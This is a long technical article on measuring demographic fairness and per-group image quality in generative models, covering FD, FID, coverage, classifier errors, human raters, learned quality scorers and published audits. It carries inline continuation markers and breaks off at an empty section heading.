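Bad images can therefore improve the score. Suppose a generator produces 90% women, then starts to fail on 30% of its images of each gender. If the classifier labels half of the failed images as women, the measured share of women is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. FD falls from 0.566 to 0.396, a 30% improvement due entirely to the failed images.

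Failures can also hide an imbalance completely. Take 1,000 images with 500 recognisable men, 300 recognisable women, and 200 failures with long hair and no proper face. If the classifier labels all the failures female, the measured split is 50/50, even though only 37.5% of the recognisable people are women.

In one real case, Choi and colleagues expected the generator trained on their reference set alone to have a low FD despite its poor images. They left it out of their main comparison because its faces were unrecognisable, which they couldn't have determined from FD alone.

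Tools that look for a face first have the opposite problem, because they drop images where they don't find one. Suppose a generator produces 500 images of each of two groups, and the detector misses 2% of the first group and 20% of the second. The classifier then receives 490 and 400 images, so the measured split is 55/45 and the FD is 0.072. A generator that actually produced 449 images of the first group and 551 of the second would get a perfect score.

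Whether 55/45 is wrong depends on the missing images. If people can still tell which group those images show, the true split is 50/50 and the detector has distorted it. If nobody can tell, 55/45 is the right split among recognisable people, but the model is drawing the second group badly, and generating more of that group wouldn't fix the drawing. With neutral prompts, the evaluator can't work out the two groups' loss rates unless people look at the dropped images, but can still put bounds on the split. Here 110 of 1,000 images are missing, so the first group's share of the whole output is between 49% and 60%.

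Both problems can occur in one paper. Onoda and colleagues trained a generator on feedback about images made in only 10 denoising steps. Such images are so rough that a detector may find no face, so they had CLIP score every image, recognisable or not. They used FairFace for one of their final evaluations, and the racial shares they plot exclude images with no detected face.

### Learning a group from few photographs

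Choi and colleagues' reweighting method makes the groups more balanced, but they warn that it reduces variation in other image features within groups, because the generator learns the under-represented group from fewer examples.

In their experiment with the most unbalanced training set and the smallest reference set, the generator trained on 15 photographs of men for every 95 of women. The ideal weight for a photograph in the biased set is 5 if it shows a man and 0.56 if it shows a woman, so each photograph of a man counts nine times as much as one of a woman. Reweighting can make half the generated images show men, but it can't add hairstyles, ages or expressions that the photographs of men don't include.

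The theory behind the method doesn't account for this loss of variation. Its main theorem assumes that the groups don't overlap and that members of each group have the same distribution in the biased and reference sets, so the within-group term is zero for the two training sets. That was a fair assumption for sets made by dividing CelebA by gender and hair colour, but it doesn't cover the generator's output. Choi and colleagues caution readers about the loss but don't measure it for each group.

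They also warned that their attribute classifiers, though highly accurate on every subgroup of photographs, could have blind spots on generated images, and they suggested human evaluation as future work. GenData has since addressed part of this concern, but only for clear portraits and easy attributes.

### Groups whose members look alike

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, measured variety within racial groups. They generated 1,000 images of each of six races with Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and passed each face through a face-recognition network, which turned it into a list of numbers. For each image, they averaged the cosine similarity between its list and the list for every other image of the same race. A higher average means the faces look more alike.

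White faces varied the most and Middle Eastern faces the least, with a mean similarity of 0.61. In the sample images, the Middle Eastern men are all bearded and brown-skinned, and the women appear to wear traditional dress.

Part of the difference between races could come from the network that measures similarity. If it had learned from fewer Middle Eastern faces, it might be worse at telling them apart, and even real photographs of them would seem more alike. A second result avoids this objection by comparing faces of the same race. The researchers fine-tuned SDXL on a more varied set of faces, taken from real Flickr photographs, to make SDXL-Div. The mean similarity fell from 0.61 to 0.41 for Middle Eastern faces and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latinx faces.

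The researchers balanced the proportions with a different model, SDXL-Inc, which has 12 fine-tuned versions of SDXL, one for each combination of race and gender, and picks one at random for each image. For "a photo of a person", it produced nearly equal shares of the six races and of the two genders. But each version was fine-tuned on SDXL's pictures of that group. The Middle Eastern versions therefore learned from the uniform faces that SDXL-Div was meant to make more varied, and their output is probably at least as uniform. SDXL-Inc could get an excellent proportion score while showing users more images of the same stereotype than SDXL did.

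AlDahoul and colleagues also tested whether this affects viewers. In one experiment, participants saw six pictures of Middle Eastern men, either all bearded (from SDXL) or with varying facial hair (from SDXL-Div), and then estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. Compared with people who had seen no pictures, those who saw only bearded men gave higher estimates, and those who saw varied facial hair gave lower ones. An experiment on women and head coverings had the same pattern. Group proportions can't explain the difference, since every picture in both conditions showed a person of the same race and gender. The researchers chose the sets to contrast sharply and asked for estimates immediately, so the result doesn't show how strong or lasting the effect of ordinary use would be.

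Mucher and colleagues found similar patterns in newer generators. They compared images using two networks, CLIP for the whole picture and another for the face alone. Their "homogeneity gap" is the average similarity between images of the same group minus the average similarity between images of different groups. In all three generators, images labelled Black resembled one another more than images of any other racial group did. Flux Schnell had the most varied faces overall, yet its homogeneity gap for Black faces was 0.110.

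White faces aren't always more varied, though. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the facial gap was 0.107 for White people and 0.065 for Asian people. For Asian people, the gaps in both Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Imagen-4 Fast were larger when measured with CLIP than with the face network, which suggests that the pictures were more alike in style than in facial features.

A group can also have a high gap either because its members look alike or because they look unlike everyone else, and the researchers acknowledge that racial groups may cluster because of shared physical features. Their comparison by skin tone uses mean facial similarity instead of the gap. In Imagen-4 Fast, this was 0.405 for the darkest skin (lightness below 40) and 0.183 for the next band (40 to 55). The difference is large, but the estimate for the darkest skin is rough because the generator produced only 40 such images. The shortage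 is a problem in itself, because a developer who corrected the proportions by generating more of these faces would get more faces that look very similar to one another.

A person's surroundings in an image can also vary by group. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025) compares images generated from prompts that differ only in the gender word, and finds that the objects in them differ too. For example, changing the gender word may change which musical instrument appears. Counting faces by group would miss this even if every face were classified correctly.

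### Balanced output with worse pictures

Methods that balance the groups can make the images worse. *FairQueue* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) found this problem with ITI-GEN, which adds learned, word-like tokens to a prompt. ITI-GEN learns one set of tokens for each category, such as smiling or not smiling, from labelled photographs, and then uses the sets equally often. Some of the images that should have been portraits instead showed a dog, several distorted faces or a vague cartoon.

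The researchers attribute the damage to the reference photographs. The smiling and unsmiling people in them also differ in pose, accessories and hair, and the learned tokens encode those differences along with the smile. To find out when this causes damage, the researchers switched prompts partway through the denoising. The images were still damaged when the learned tokens came first and an ordinary written prompt followed, but they came out well in the reverse order. The tokens did most of their damage in the early steps because those steps set the overall layout.

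The paper's method, FairQueue, therefore uses the plain prompt "A headshot of a person" for the first 10 of 50 steps, then switches to the learned tokens, with extra emphasis on them to keep the attribute visible. The table gives results for smiling, where the target was equal shares of smiling and unsmiling people. Lower is better for both scores.

| Version | FD | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt only | 0.211 | 76.9 |
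| ITI-GEN | 0.124 | 88.6 |
| ITI-GEN with extra emphasis on the tokens | 0.050 | 89.4 |
| FairQueue | 0.069 | 80.0 |

The version with the best FD has the worst FID. The researchers call its improvement in fairness deceptive and say its output includes "smiling cartoons", which a smile classifier can count as smiling faces.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also compared images that ITI-GEN and FairQueue generated from the same noise, and labeled the attribute, with "unidentifiable" as an option. FD here comes from their labels.

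| Attribute | FD, ITI-GEN | FD, FairQueue | Preferred FairQueue's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.106 | 0.014 | 98.7% |
| High cheekbones | 0.144 | 0.021 | 97.3% |
| Gender | 0.014 | 0.014 | 67.0% |
| Young | 0.014 | 0.028 | 62.0% |

The last two rows are the most useful. An FD of 0.014 on 200 images means a split of 102 to 98, so both methods were practically balanced on gender, yet people chose FairQueue two thirds of the time. For age, people preferred the method with the slightly worse FD. Classifier error can't explain these preferences, because there was no classifier.

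Onoda and colleagues tested two other methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with 16 images for each of 200 occupation prompts, and found that both reduced quality. Their Fairness Score is 1 minus the normalised total variation distance from equal shares, so a score of 1 means the shares are equal. The table gives the score for five racial groups, as labelled by FairFace. PickScore predicts which images people will prefer, text alignment measures how well an image fits its prompt, and the aesthetic score predicts how attractive people will find it.

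| Method | Fairness Score | PickScore | Text alignment | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.494 | 0.784 | 0.222 | 5.42 |
| FairImagen | 0.516 | 0.731 | 0.152 | 5.42 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.738 | 0.733 | 0.156 | 5.51 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.771 | 0.793 | 0.225 | 5.56 |

FairImagen and Weak Guidance improved the proportions, but their images fitted the prompts much less well. MultiMaxPO, the researchers' own method, improved the proportions most without lowering any of the three quality scores, so balancing a generator's output doesn't have to make it worse. The comparison is slightly unfair to the other two methods, because the researchers ran them at the settings that gave the highest Fairness Score, and a gentler setting might have reduced quality less. The quality scores are also averages over everyone depicted, so if a method worsened only the pictures of Indian people, the scores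 would fall slightly and the table wouldn't show which pictures were worse.

### Pairing the score with a quality measure

Choi and colleagues, who introduced FD, did not propose it as a complete evaluation. Their paper lists FD as a measure of the balance of groups, and FID or a similar score as a measure of the quality of the samples. Anyone who approves a generator on FD alone has left out the check on sample quality.

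The second measure, FID, catches many of the failures that FD misses. A generator with two memorised faces would have a very poor FID, because its images have almost none of the variety of real photographs. FID would also detect unrecognisable smears, and it did detect the smiling cartoons. An evaluator who requires both a low FD and a low FID will reject all the crude failures.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) can miss subtle failures in how a generator depicts a group. It is normally computed once for all groups together, so it can't show which group is depicted badly. It compares only the means and covariances of the pooled image features, so unusually varied images of men can offset images of women who all look alike.

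FID can also miss differences that people notice. In the FairQueue paper's automatic tests on gender, ITI-GEN had an FID of 78.9 and FairQueue 78.3, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.5 over five runs. These scores are too close to distinguish the two methods, although people preferred FairQueue's images two to one. Text alignment scores did differ, at 0.655 for ITI-GEN and 0.676 for FairQueue, so one quality measure may show a difference that another does not.

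Choi and colleagues also warn that, even against a balanced reference set, FID can give a better score to a generator trained on more data with little or no bias correction, because correcting the bias slightly reduces visual quality. Teo and colleagues computed FID for FairQueue against FFHQ, which they call a fair dataset although most of its faces are white. This doesn't distort a comparison between two methods with the same proportions, but it could give a generator a worse score for producing equal shares of skin tones.

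FD and FID can favor different versions of a generator, and neither score determines how much of one to trade for the other. For smiling, one version had an FD of 0.050 and an FID of 89.4, and another had 0.069 and 80.0. Most people would choose the second after looking at the pictures. The evaluator can set a maximum for each score before the test. The FID maximum has to apply to each group separately, or the smallest groups will have the least influence on whether the generator passes.

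## Measuring fidelity and diversity within each group

Even with a balanced reference set, a single FID computed over all groups can be nearly perfect when one group has lost most of its variety. Researchers still rely on this pooled score. For example, *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024) uses FID to measure how closely a generator approximates an unbiased distribution.

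### How pooling hides a group

With μ for the mean of the image features, C for their covariance matrix, and r and g for real and generated images, the formula is

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each image is just one number, this becomes (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation.

Suppose two groups are equally common, and their real images follow the normal distributions N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1). A generator produces the groups in equal shares and matches the first group's distribution exactly, but it shrinks the second group's standard deviation from 1 to 0.2, so that group's images look much alike.

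1. The pooled real images and the pooled generated images both have a mean of 0.
2. The real variance is 1 within the groups plus 4 from the gap between them. The total is 5, and the standard deviation is 2.236.
3. The generated variances within the groups are 1 and 0.04, which average 0.52. Adding 4 gives 4.52, and the standard deviation is 2.126.
4. The pooled distance is (2.236 − 2.126)² = 0.012.

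The second group's own distance is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, more than 50 times the pooled distance. A generator that reproduced both groups perfectly but in a 53/47 split would have a pooled distance of 0.014. By the pooled score, a trivial imbalance is therefore slightly worse than the loss of four fifths of a group's spread.

The pooled score is low because most of the pooled variance comes from the gap between the groups, which the generator reproduces. A mismatch within a smaller group is even easier to miss. If the second group made up 10% of both sets, the pooled distance would be 0.001.

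Errors in two groups can also cancel. If the generator widened the first group's standard deviation to 1.4, the variances within the groups would average (1.96 + 0.04)/2 = 1. The pooled distance would then be 0, even though the distances for the separate groups would be 0.16 and 0.64. Exact cancellation is unlikely because real image features have thousands of dimensions, so dilution is the more realistic danger.

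### FID and kernel distance by group

The obvious remedy is to sort the real and generated images by group and compute a separate FID for each. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023) reports such scores by gender, race and age for GANs and diffusion models. A group's FID rises if its images are poor or lack variety, but the score doesn't show which. In the one-dimensional case, a distance of 0.64 could also arise if the group kept its full variety but every image was shifted by 0.8.

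Kernel Inception Distance (KID) is an alternative that compares images in pairs, using a formula called a kernel to score how similar their features are, rather than summarising the images by a mean and a covariance. KID is the average similarity between two different real images, plus the average between two different generated images, minus twice the average between a real and a generated image. If both sets come from the same distribution, the result is 0 on average. KID doesn't separate poor images from lost variety either.

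Both distances depend on the network that supplies the features. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, compared their own medical image generator, CompDiff, with RoentGen-v2 and FairDiffusion. (This FairDiffusion is a medical method, not the one that Jung and colleagues tested.) For photographs of the retina, CompDiff had the lowest FID with Inception features, 60.1 against FairDiffusion's 64.2. With features from a network trained on radiological images, FairDiffusion did slightly better, with 5.51 against CompDiff's 5.76.

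### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Four other measures are meant to assess image quality and variety separately. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) gave precision and recall their usual definitions, and *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposed density and coverage as replacements. All four start by drawing a ball around each image in feature space. The ball's radius is the distance to the image's k-th nearest neighbour in the same set, so balls are small where images are crowded.

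- Precision is the share of generated images that lie inside at least one real image's ball.
- Recall is the share of real images that lie inside at least one generated image's ball.
- Density is the average number of real balls that contain a generated image, divided by k. It can exceed 1.
- Coverage is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated image.

In this example, four real images lie at positions 0, 3, 5 and 9 on a line, and k = 1. Their balls run from −3 to 3, 1 to 5, 3 to 7 and 5 to 13. The table compares a generator that makes four near-copies with one that makes three near-copies and one severe failure.

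| Generated images | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, 4.2, 4.4, 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4.1, 4.2, 4.4, 20 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Precision and density are high for the near-copies, and only recall and coverage show that they are all alike. The failure at 20 lowers precision, as it should, but it also raises recall from 0 to 0.5. Its nearest neighbour is 15.6 away, so its ball is large enough to include the real images at 5 and 9. Coverage doesn't change, because it uses only the balls around real images.

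For the two normal distributions, with k = 5 and 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images per group, the second group would have a precision and density of about 1. Its recall would be a little under 0.6, and its coverage would be about 0.41, compared with about 0.97 for a perfect generator. Pooling the groups would give a coverage of about 0.69, which reveals the problem more clearly than a pooled FID of 0.012 but doesn't show which group is responsible.

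| Measure, computed for one group | Detects poor images | Detects lost variety |
|---|---|---|
| FID or KID | Yes | Yes, in the same number |
| Precision, density | Yes | No |
| Recall | No, and they can raise it | Yes |
| Coverage | Weakly | Yes |
| Human rating of single images | Yes | No |

Recall and coverage can rank generators in opposite orders. Ibrahim and colleagues compared three generators of chest X-rays. RoentGen-v2 had the highest recall (0.480) but the lowest coverage (0.084), while CompDiff had a recall of 0.387 and the highest coverage (0.139). RoentGen-v2 also had the lowest precision, so scattered poor images may have inflated its recall, as in the example.

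### Differences that these measures miss

In *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested these measures and eight others on artificial distributions where the right answer was known. Every measure failed many of the tests. The researchers conclude that the measures can help compare generators, if used with care, but none can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms.

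Some of their tests are especially relevant to groups. In one, the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and were identical in many others, and every measure failed. A generator that gives all the men of one ethnicity a beard but varies everything else might similarly escape detection. In another test, the real data had two separate clusters and the generator produced one wide cluster spanning both. No diversity measure passed the basic criterion.

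The third test, like the worked case, compared normal distributions with different standard deviations. Recall met the basic criterion, but coverage did not. The test was harder than the worked case because it also included generated distributions that were too wide and used up to 64 dimensions. Still, coverage's success in the one-dimensional worked case is weak evidence that it would work on real image features.

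Coverage can be too high because one generated image may lie inside the balls around many real images. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) notes that a few images can therefore cover a crowded region, after which adding more there may not raise the score. *GICDM* (2026) describes generated "hubs" that lie close to many real images and inflate coverage. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) tested these measures with real photographs in place of generated ones, and they still didn't respond correctly as the set became denser. *CADMA* (2026) describes a similar problem with recall, which can be high for a generator that covers the real distribution poorly. A group whose images repeat a few typical faces could therefore look more varied than it is.

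### Small groups get worse scores

Chance differences inflate FID, as they do FD, most of all in small samples. Suppose the network reduces each image to ten independent numbers with a variance of 1, and the generator is perfect. With n real and n generated images, FID would average about 75/n. A group with 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images would score about 0.075, and a group with 100 of each would score about 0.75, more than the 0.64 of the group that had lost most of its variety. An evaluator could easily mistake the smaller group's higher score for discrimination against it.

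Inception produces 2,048 numbers per image, so evaluators usually generate tens of thousands of images. *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis* (2026), for example, used 50,000 for FID and KID because both are inaccurate on small datasets. KID is not systematically inflated, but it is still noisy when the sample is small. Generating more images also doesn't increase the number of real photographs available for comparison, which are often scarce for small groups.

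Every group should therefore have the same number of real images and the same number of generated ones, even if that means discarding most of the majority group's images. Equal numbers don't remove the problem completely. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) showed that the inflation depends on the generator, so one generator can beat another just because its inflation is smaller. Inflation can also differ between groups. In the ten-number example, a group with twice the variance has twice the inflation at the same sample size.

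Chong and Forsyth's remedy is to compute FID at several sample sizes and extrapolate to an infinite sample. A simpler check is to compare two random sets of real photographs from the same group, each as large as the sets in the main comparison. The result is roughly the score a perfect generator would get for that group.

Ibrahim and colleagues faced this problem with combinations of age, sex and race. The rarest combinations in their training data had only 47 to 92 chest X-rays each, from 26 to 48 patients. When they recomputed their comparisons, the best-scoring generator stayed the same in 41 of 42 combinations with a corrected FID and in 38 with KID. These results support the ranking of generators within one combination, where every generator is compared with the same number of real images. They are weaker evidence on whether a generator produces worse X-rays for elderly Asian women than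 for middle-aged white men, because those two scores are computed from very different numbers of real images.

### Sorting by classifier contaminates minority groups

Computing any of these scores from neutral prompts requires sorting the generated images into groups. Suppose a generator's output is 90% majority and 10% minority, and a classifier labels 95% of each group correctly. Of 10,000 images, it correctly labels 950 as minority, but it also labels 450 of the 9,000 majority images as minority. So 450 of the 1,400 images labelled minority (32%) are mislabelled, compared with only 0.6% of those labelled majority.

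Classifier mistakes can have a large effect on a distance. Suppose the majority follows N(−2, 1) and the minority N(2, 1), the generator reproduces both perfectly, and the classifier's mistakes are random. The majority's Fréchet distance would be about 0.003 and the minority's about 2.9. In practice, the difference would be smaller because misclassified images tend to resemble the group they are assigned to. Vérine and colleagues' test of equal quality is vulnerable to this problem because they also sorted faces with a classifier.

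Contamination can also hide a lack of diversity. If a generator produces nearly identical images of women, a few hundred images of men misclassified as women will make the group look more varied.

Running the same classifier on the reference photographs cancels the effect only if the groups make up the same shares of the reference and generated sets. In a balanced reference set, 5% of the images labelled minority would be mislabelled, compared with 32% of the generated ones. Keeping only the images that the classifier is most confident about reduces contamination, but discards the group's least typical members and so understates its variety.

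The best solution is usually to have people check the images labelled minority. In the example, they would look at 1,400 images and keep 950 of the 1,000 minority images. The other 50, which may be atypical, are among the 8,600 images labelled majority, so a random sample of those is worth checking too.

Naming the group in the prompt makes sorting unnecessary, but it may produce faces that are more typical of the group than those from neutral prompts.

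### Human ratings

People can judge images without a feature network. In *Limitations of Face Image Generation* (2023), survey participants rated generated faces, and the ratings varied by demographic group in every dataset except one, a set of celebrities from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Editing the faces with a method called SEGA lowered their quality for every group, but by different amounts. The groups with the best original images weren't consistently the ones that SEGA edited most accurately.

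Ibrahim and colleagues asked two radiologists to rate generated chest X-rays for 16 combinations of age, sex and race that they had left out of the generators' training data. The radiologists didn't know which generator had made each image, and the researchers mixed in some unlabeled real X-rays. On a five-point scale of realism, the real images averaged 4.92, CompDiff's 4.17, FairDiffusion's 4.13 and RoentGen-v2's 2.36.

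Across the same 16 combinations, CompDiff's average FID was about 1.2 better than FairDiffusion's, which was about 1.1 better than RoentGen-v2's. The radiologists, however, saw almost no difference between CompDiff and FairDiffusion and a very large one between those two and RoentGen-v2. CompDiff's advantage in FID may come from variety, which people could judge only by comparing whole grids of images from each group.

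Hiding real images among the generated ones is worth copying, with real images from every group, because raters may have preferences of their own. Comparing groups also requires many more ratings. The radiologists gave 288 ratings, an average of 18 per combination, and these were split among the generators and the real images. That is far too few to identify the combination with the worst images.

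### Learned quality scorers

A model trained to predict people's judgements is cheaper than a panel of raters, but it may score some groups higher regardless of quality. In an August audit, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) tested four such models: LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward. Xu took 210 photographs from FairFace and 54 images from Stable Diffusion XL and made the skin in each one darker and lighter in steps, up to 15 points on CIELAB's 100-point lightness scale. Everything else stayed the same, so pose and background couldn't explain a change in score.

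On the photographs, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore both gave lower scores when the skin was changed in either direction. Applying the same change to everything except the skin lowered the scores about as much. Xu concludes that these two scorers mainly reward unaltered pictures, and calls this a fidelity preference. HPSv2's scores hardly changed, and the change in ImageReward's scores was too small to distinguish from chance.

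On generated images, however, LAION-Aesthetics scored the darker versions higher. The images it selected as the best of four candidates were darker than randomly selected ones by 26.1 degrees on a standard skin-tone scale, or about one of the six Fitzpatrick types. On photographs, the shift was 0.2 degrees and not significant. HPSv2's selections were 14.3 degrees darker than random on generated images and 4.3 degrees lighter on photographs.

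Xu treats the large shift on generated images as an artefact of how Stable Diffusion XL renders different skin tones, which may well be right as an assessment of the scorer. But anyone comparing groups in a generator's output is scoring generated images, so the artefact would affect their results.

The audit also doesn't show whether the scorers give higher scores to whole groups, because lightening a person's skin doesn't change their features or hair. Xu cites a larger study by Abdel Magid and colleagues, which compared matched images of people of different races and found that ImageReward and HPS ranked white people highest. Preference scores aren't reliable even as a test of image quality. PickScore, which Onoda and colleagues used to check that balancing hadn't harmed their images, gave strongly blurred photographs higher scores than the originals.

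Developers of face-recognition systems use another kind of scorer, which flags photographs that are too poor to match. The evidence on whether these scorers are biased is mixed. *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment* (2022) found that scorers designed for faces tended to favour white people, and that general-purpose image scorers were less biased. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) found no substantial group differences across four datasets for most of the algorithms it covered. The exceptions were average brightness and dynamic range, which varied with skin tone.

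If a scorer rates some groups higher by a fixed amount, an evaluator can correct for this by also scoring real photographs of each group and comparing how far each group's generated images score below its real ones. This wouldn't remove a bias like that of LAION-Aesthetics, which appeared only on generated images.

### Precision and coverage by region

*DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023) measures fidelity and diversity by world region, using images of objects rather than people. The real images come from GeoDE, a collection of photographs that residents of six regions took of everyday things. The researchers selected 27 objects with 180 photographs per object and region, or 4,860 real images per region, and generated the same number with each of five text-to-image models. The prompts named the object alone, the object and a region, or the object and a country.

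They measured realism by precision and variety by coverage, and their reasons also apply to images of people. They avoided recall because unusual images can inflate it. They avoided density because it gives higher scores to images in crowded parts of the real distribution, and the distribution is more spread out for regions with more economic variety.

When the prompt named only the object, the scores were similar for all regions. When it also named a region, precision and coverage were generally lower for Africa, West Asia and East Asia than for Europe and the Americas. Cars "in Africa" were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert-like settings, which are rare in the African photographs. Naming a country instead of a region raised coverage in most regions for every model except GLIDE. Version 2.1 of the latent diffusion model tended to score lower than the older version 1.5, so general progress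 in image quality had not improved the images of every region.

A sharp, convincing image of an SUV in the desert counts as unrealistic if no African photograph in the reference set looks like it, so low precision doesn't necessarily mean a bad picture. The result depends heavily on the reference set. When Hall and colleagues repeated the test with DollarStreet, whose photographers concentrated on poor and remote places, naming the region improved the scores for Africa because the stereotyped images were closer to those photographs. They also warn that Inception was trained on few images from outside the West and may be more accurate on Western scenes.

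### Faces rebuilt from tiny images

*Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* evaluated five methods that turn a 16-by-16-pixel image of a face into a 128-by-128-pixel one. The researchers trained each method once on the balanced FairFace photographs and once on UnfairFace, a subset in which more than 80% of the faces are white. They tested the methods on 200 faces from each of seven racial groups and used a classifier to check whether each rebuilt face kept the original's apparent race.

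| Method | Race changed, trained on UnfairFace | Race changed, trained on FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% |
| pSp | 56% | 37% |
| fair-pSp | 46% | 30% |
| Posterior Sampling | 33% | 31% |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% |

Most of the disparity doesn't show in these averages. The study also reports the largest gap between any group's share of the successes and an equal share of one seventh. For DDRM trained on UnfairFace, this gap was 0.27, and white faces had the largest share. These figures imply that DDRM preserved the race of about 92% of white faces but an average of only about 22% in the other six groups. The two training sets differ in size as well as balance. UnfairFace has about 20,000 images and FairFace about 87,000, so some of the improvement could come from having more data.

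The measure has two weaknesses as a test of quality by group. It compares the groups only with one another, so a method that preserved race for just 10% of every group would get a perfect score. It also relies on a classifier that is only about 71% accurate on FairFace. The researchers used only test faces that the classifier had labelled correctly, but it could still mislabel the rebuilt faces.

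They also measured sharpness and visual similarity, but averaged the scores over all races. The diffusion-based methods' results looked less blurry for white faces. Averaging the existing sharpness scores separately for each race would have tested that impression.

### Why some groups come out worse

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, give a general definition of unequal quality and an account of its causes. The systems they studied generate synthetic census records and treat race and gender as explicit attributes. A user can therefore request any group proportions, which leaves only the quality of each group's records to assess.

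Their definition of disparate impact starts with any measure of usefulness, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on the synthetic records. For each group, the evaluator calculates how much usefulness changes when synthetic records replace real ones. The generator has no disparate impact if these changes differ by no more than a stated tolerance between any two groups. The evaluator subtracts the result for real data because a group may be harder to classify even with real records, a difficulty the generator didn't cause. Because real data are the standard, the definition can't detect bias they already contain.

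The researchers identify several causes, which can add up:

- The model may be too simple for one group's patterns but adequate for another's.
- A small group supplies fewer records, so the model estimates its patterns less accurately.
- A training procedure that chooses one structure for everyone may choose the one that suits the majority.
- Random noise added to protect privacy drowns out more of a small group's signal.

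They tested the first two separately with synthetic data. Cutting one group's share from 50% to 10% disadvantaged that group with every method. Giving one group more complicated patterns disadvantaged it when the model was too simple to represent them. Making both changes increased the disparity further.

They then used nearly 490,000 US census records, with about ten times as many white people as Black people. The table shows the total variation distance between real and synthetic data for two methods without privacy noise, averaged over pairs of attributes and multiplied by 100.

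| Method | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, one model for everyone | 3.17 | 3.48 | 12.03 | 11.21 |
| AIM, a model for each group | 1.55 | 1.72 | 2.98 | 3.16 |
| GreedyBayes, one model for everyone | 4.18 | 4.12 | 11.15 | 12.65 |
| GreedyBayes, a model for each group | 2.26 | 2.08 | 3.91 | 3.67 |

Separate models helped every group and removed most of the gap, which suggests that the shared model had mainly fitted the white majority. Some of the remaining gap may be due to chance, because the sampling noise in such a distance is about three times as large with a tenth of the records. Separate models helped much less under strong privacy protection.

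Andrey and colleagues expect the same causes to operate in image generators, but the causes are harder to isolate there because nobody can list which distributions a deep network can learn. Choi and colleagues describe an example of the second cause when they warn about groups with few training photographs.

A smaller distance didn't always make the records more useful. The researchers trained classifiers to predict income level and measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With one GreedyBayes model for everyone, training on synthetic records instead of real ones lowered AUROC for Black men by 6.14 percentage points. With separate models the loss was 8.26 points, even though their synthetic records were much closer to the real ones. White men's loss fell from 5.42 points to 2.74. If a generator's output will serve as training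 data, the evaluator therefore has to train a classifier on it and test that classifier on each group.

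## What published audits measure and omit

Based on the steps so far, a published audit should state the groups, the target, the number of images, and the classifier and its accuracy for each group. It should also correct for the classifier's errors and measure some property within each group. None of the recent audits does all of this.

In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight text-to-image models and three debiasing methods with 47,040 prompts. Mucher and colleagues compared the output of three generators with US Census data. Developers also report tests of their own models in system cards or model cards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives demographic figures for 4o image generation, the image generator built into GPT-4o, and for the older DALL·E 3.

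| | Luo and colleagues | Mucher and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Two sexes, three age bands, four races | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino, Other | Two genders, seven races, four skin tones |
| Target | World population; US labour statistics for occupations | US Census figures for each prompt | None stated |
| Classifier | Mini-InternVL, fine-tuned on FairFace | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not named |
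| Validation | 1,000 generated images: 100% for sex, 98.6% for race, 95.2% for age | 300 generated images: average kappa of 0.715 with two people | None published |
| Images | 8 per prompt | 100 for each of 150 prompts, per generator | 20 per prompt; number of prompts not given |
| Error correction | None | None | None reported |
| Within-group measure | None | Skin tone, similarity of images | None |
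| Main result | More imbalance in race and age than in sex | All three generators underrepresent Black people | Mostly male and white, but less so than DALL·E 3 |

### The targets

Luo and colleagues use United Nations population data for general prompts. These data are broken down by country, age and sex but not by race, so a racial target requires further assumptions. For occupations, they use Bureau of Labor Statistics data, which have a single figure for Asian workers, although the audit separates East Asian from South Asian people. Luo and colleagues call both sources practical proxies, not universal fairness targets, which at least partly answers Smith and colleagues' complaint that audits rarely defend their targets.

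Mucher and colleagues use US figures for every prompt, including those that don't mention the US. Against these figures, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo did worst, with an average total variation distance of 0.452. For example, it drew far more Asian chief executives and actors than would match the census figures. The researchers point out that Asian people make up a much larger share of the world population than of the US population, so the model's output might have scored better against the general target that Luo and colleagues use.

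In practice, OpenAI's target is equal shares, because its main score rises as the groups approach them and the company treats a higher score as progress. It nevertheless writes that its data don't imply a single correct balance. It makes an exception to the equal-shares target for prompts where history or the wording determines which attributes people should have, such as "The founding fathers". For those, it reports how often the people in the images have the expected attributes. This measure, which would have detected the Gemini failure of 2024, was 92% for DALL·E 3 and 97% for 4o image generation.

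### Race without a racial prompt

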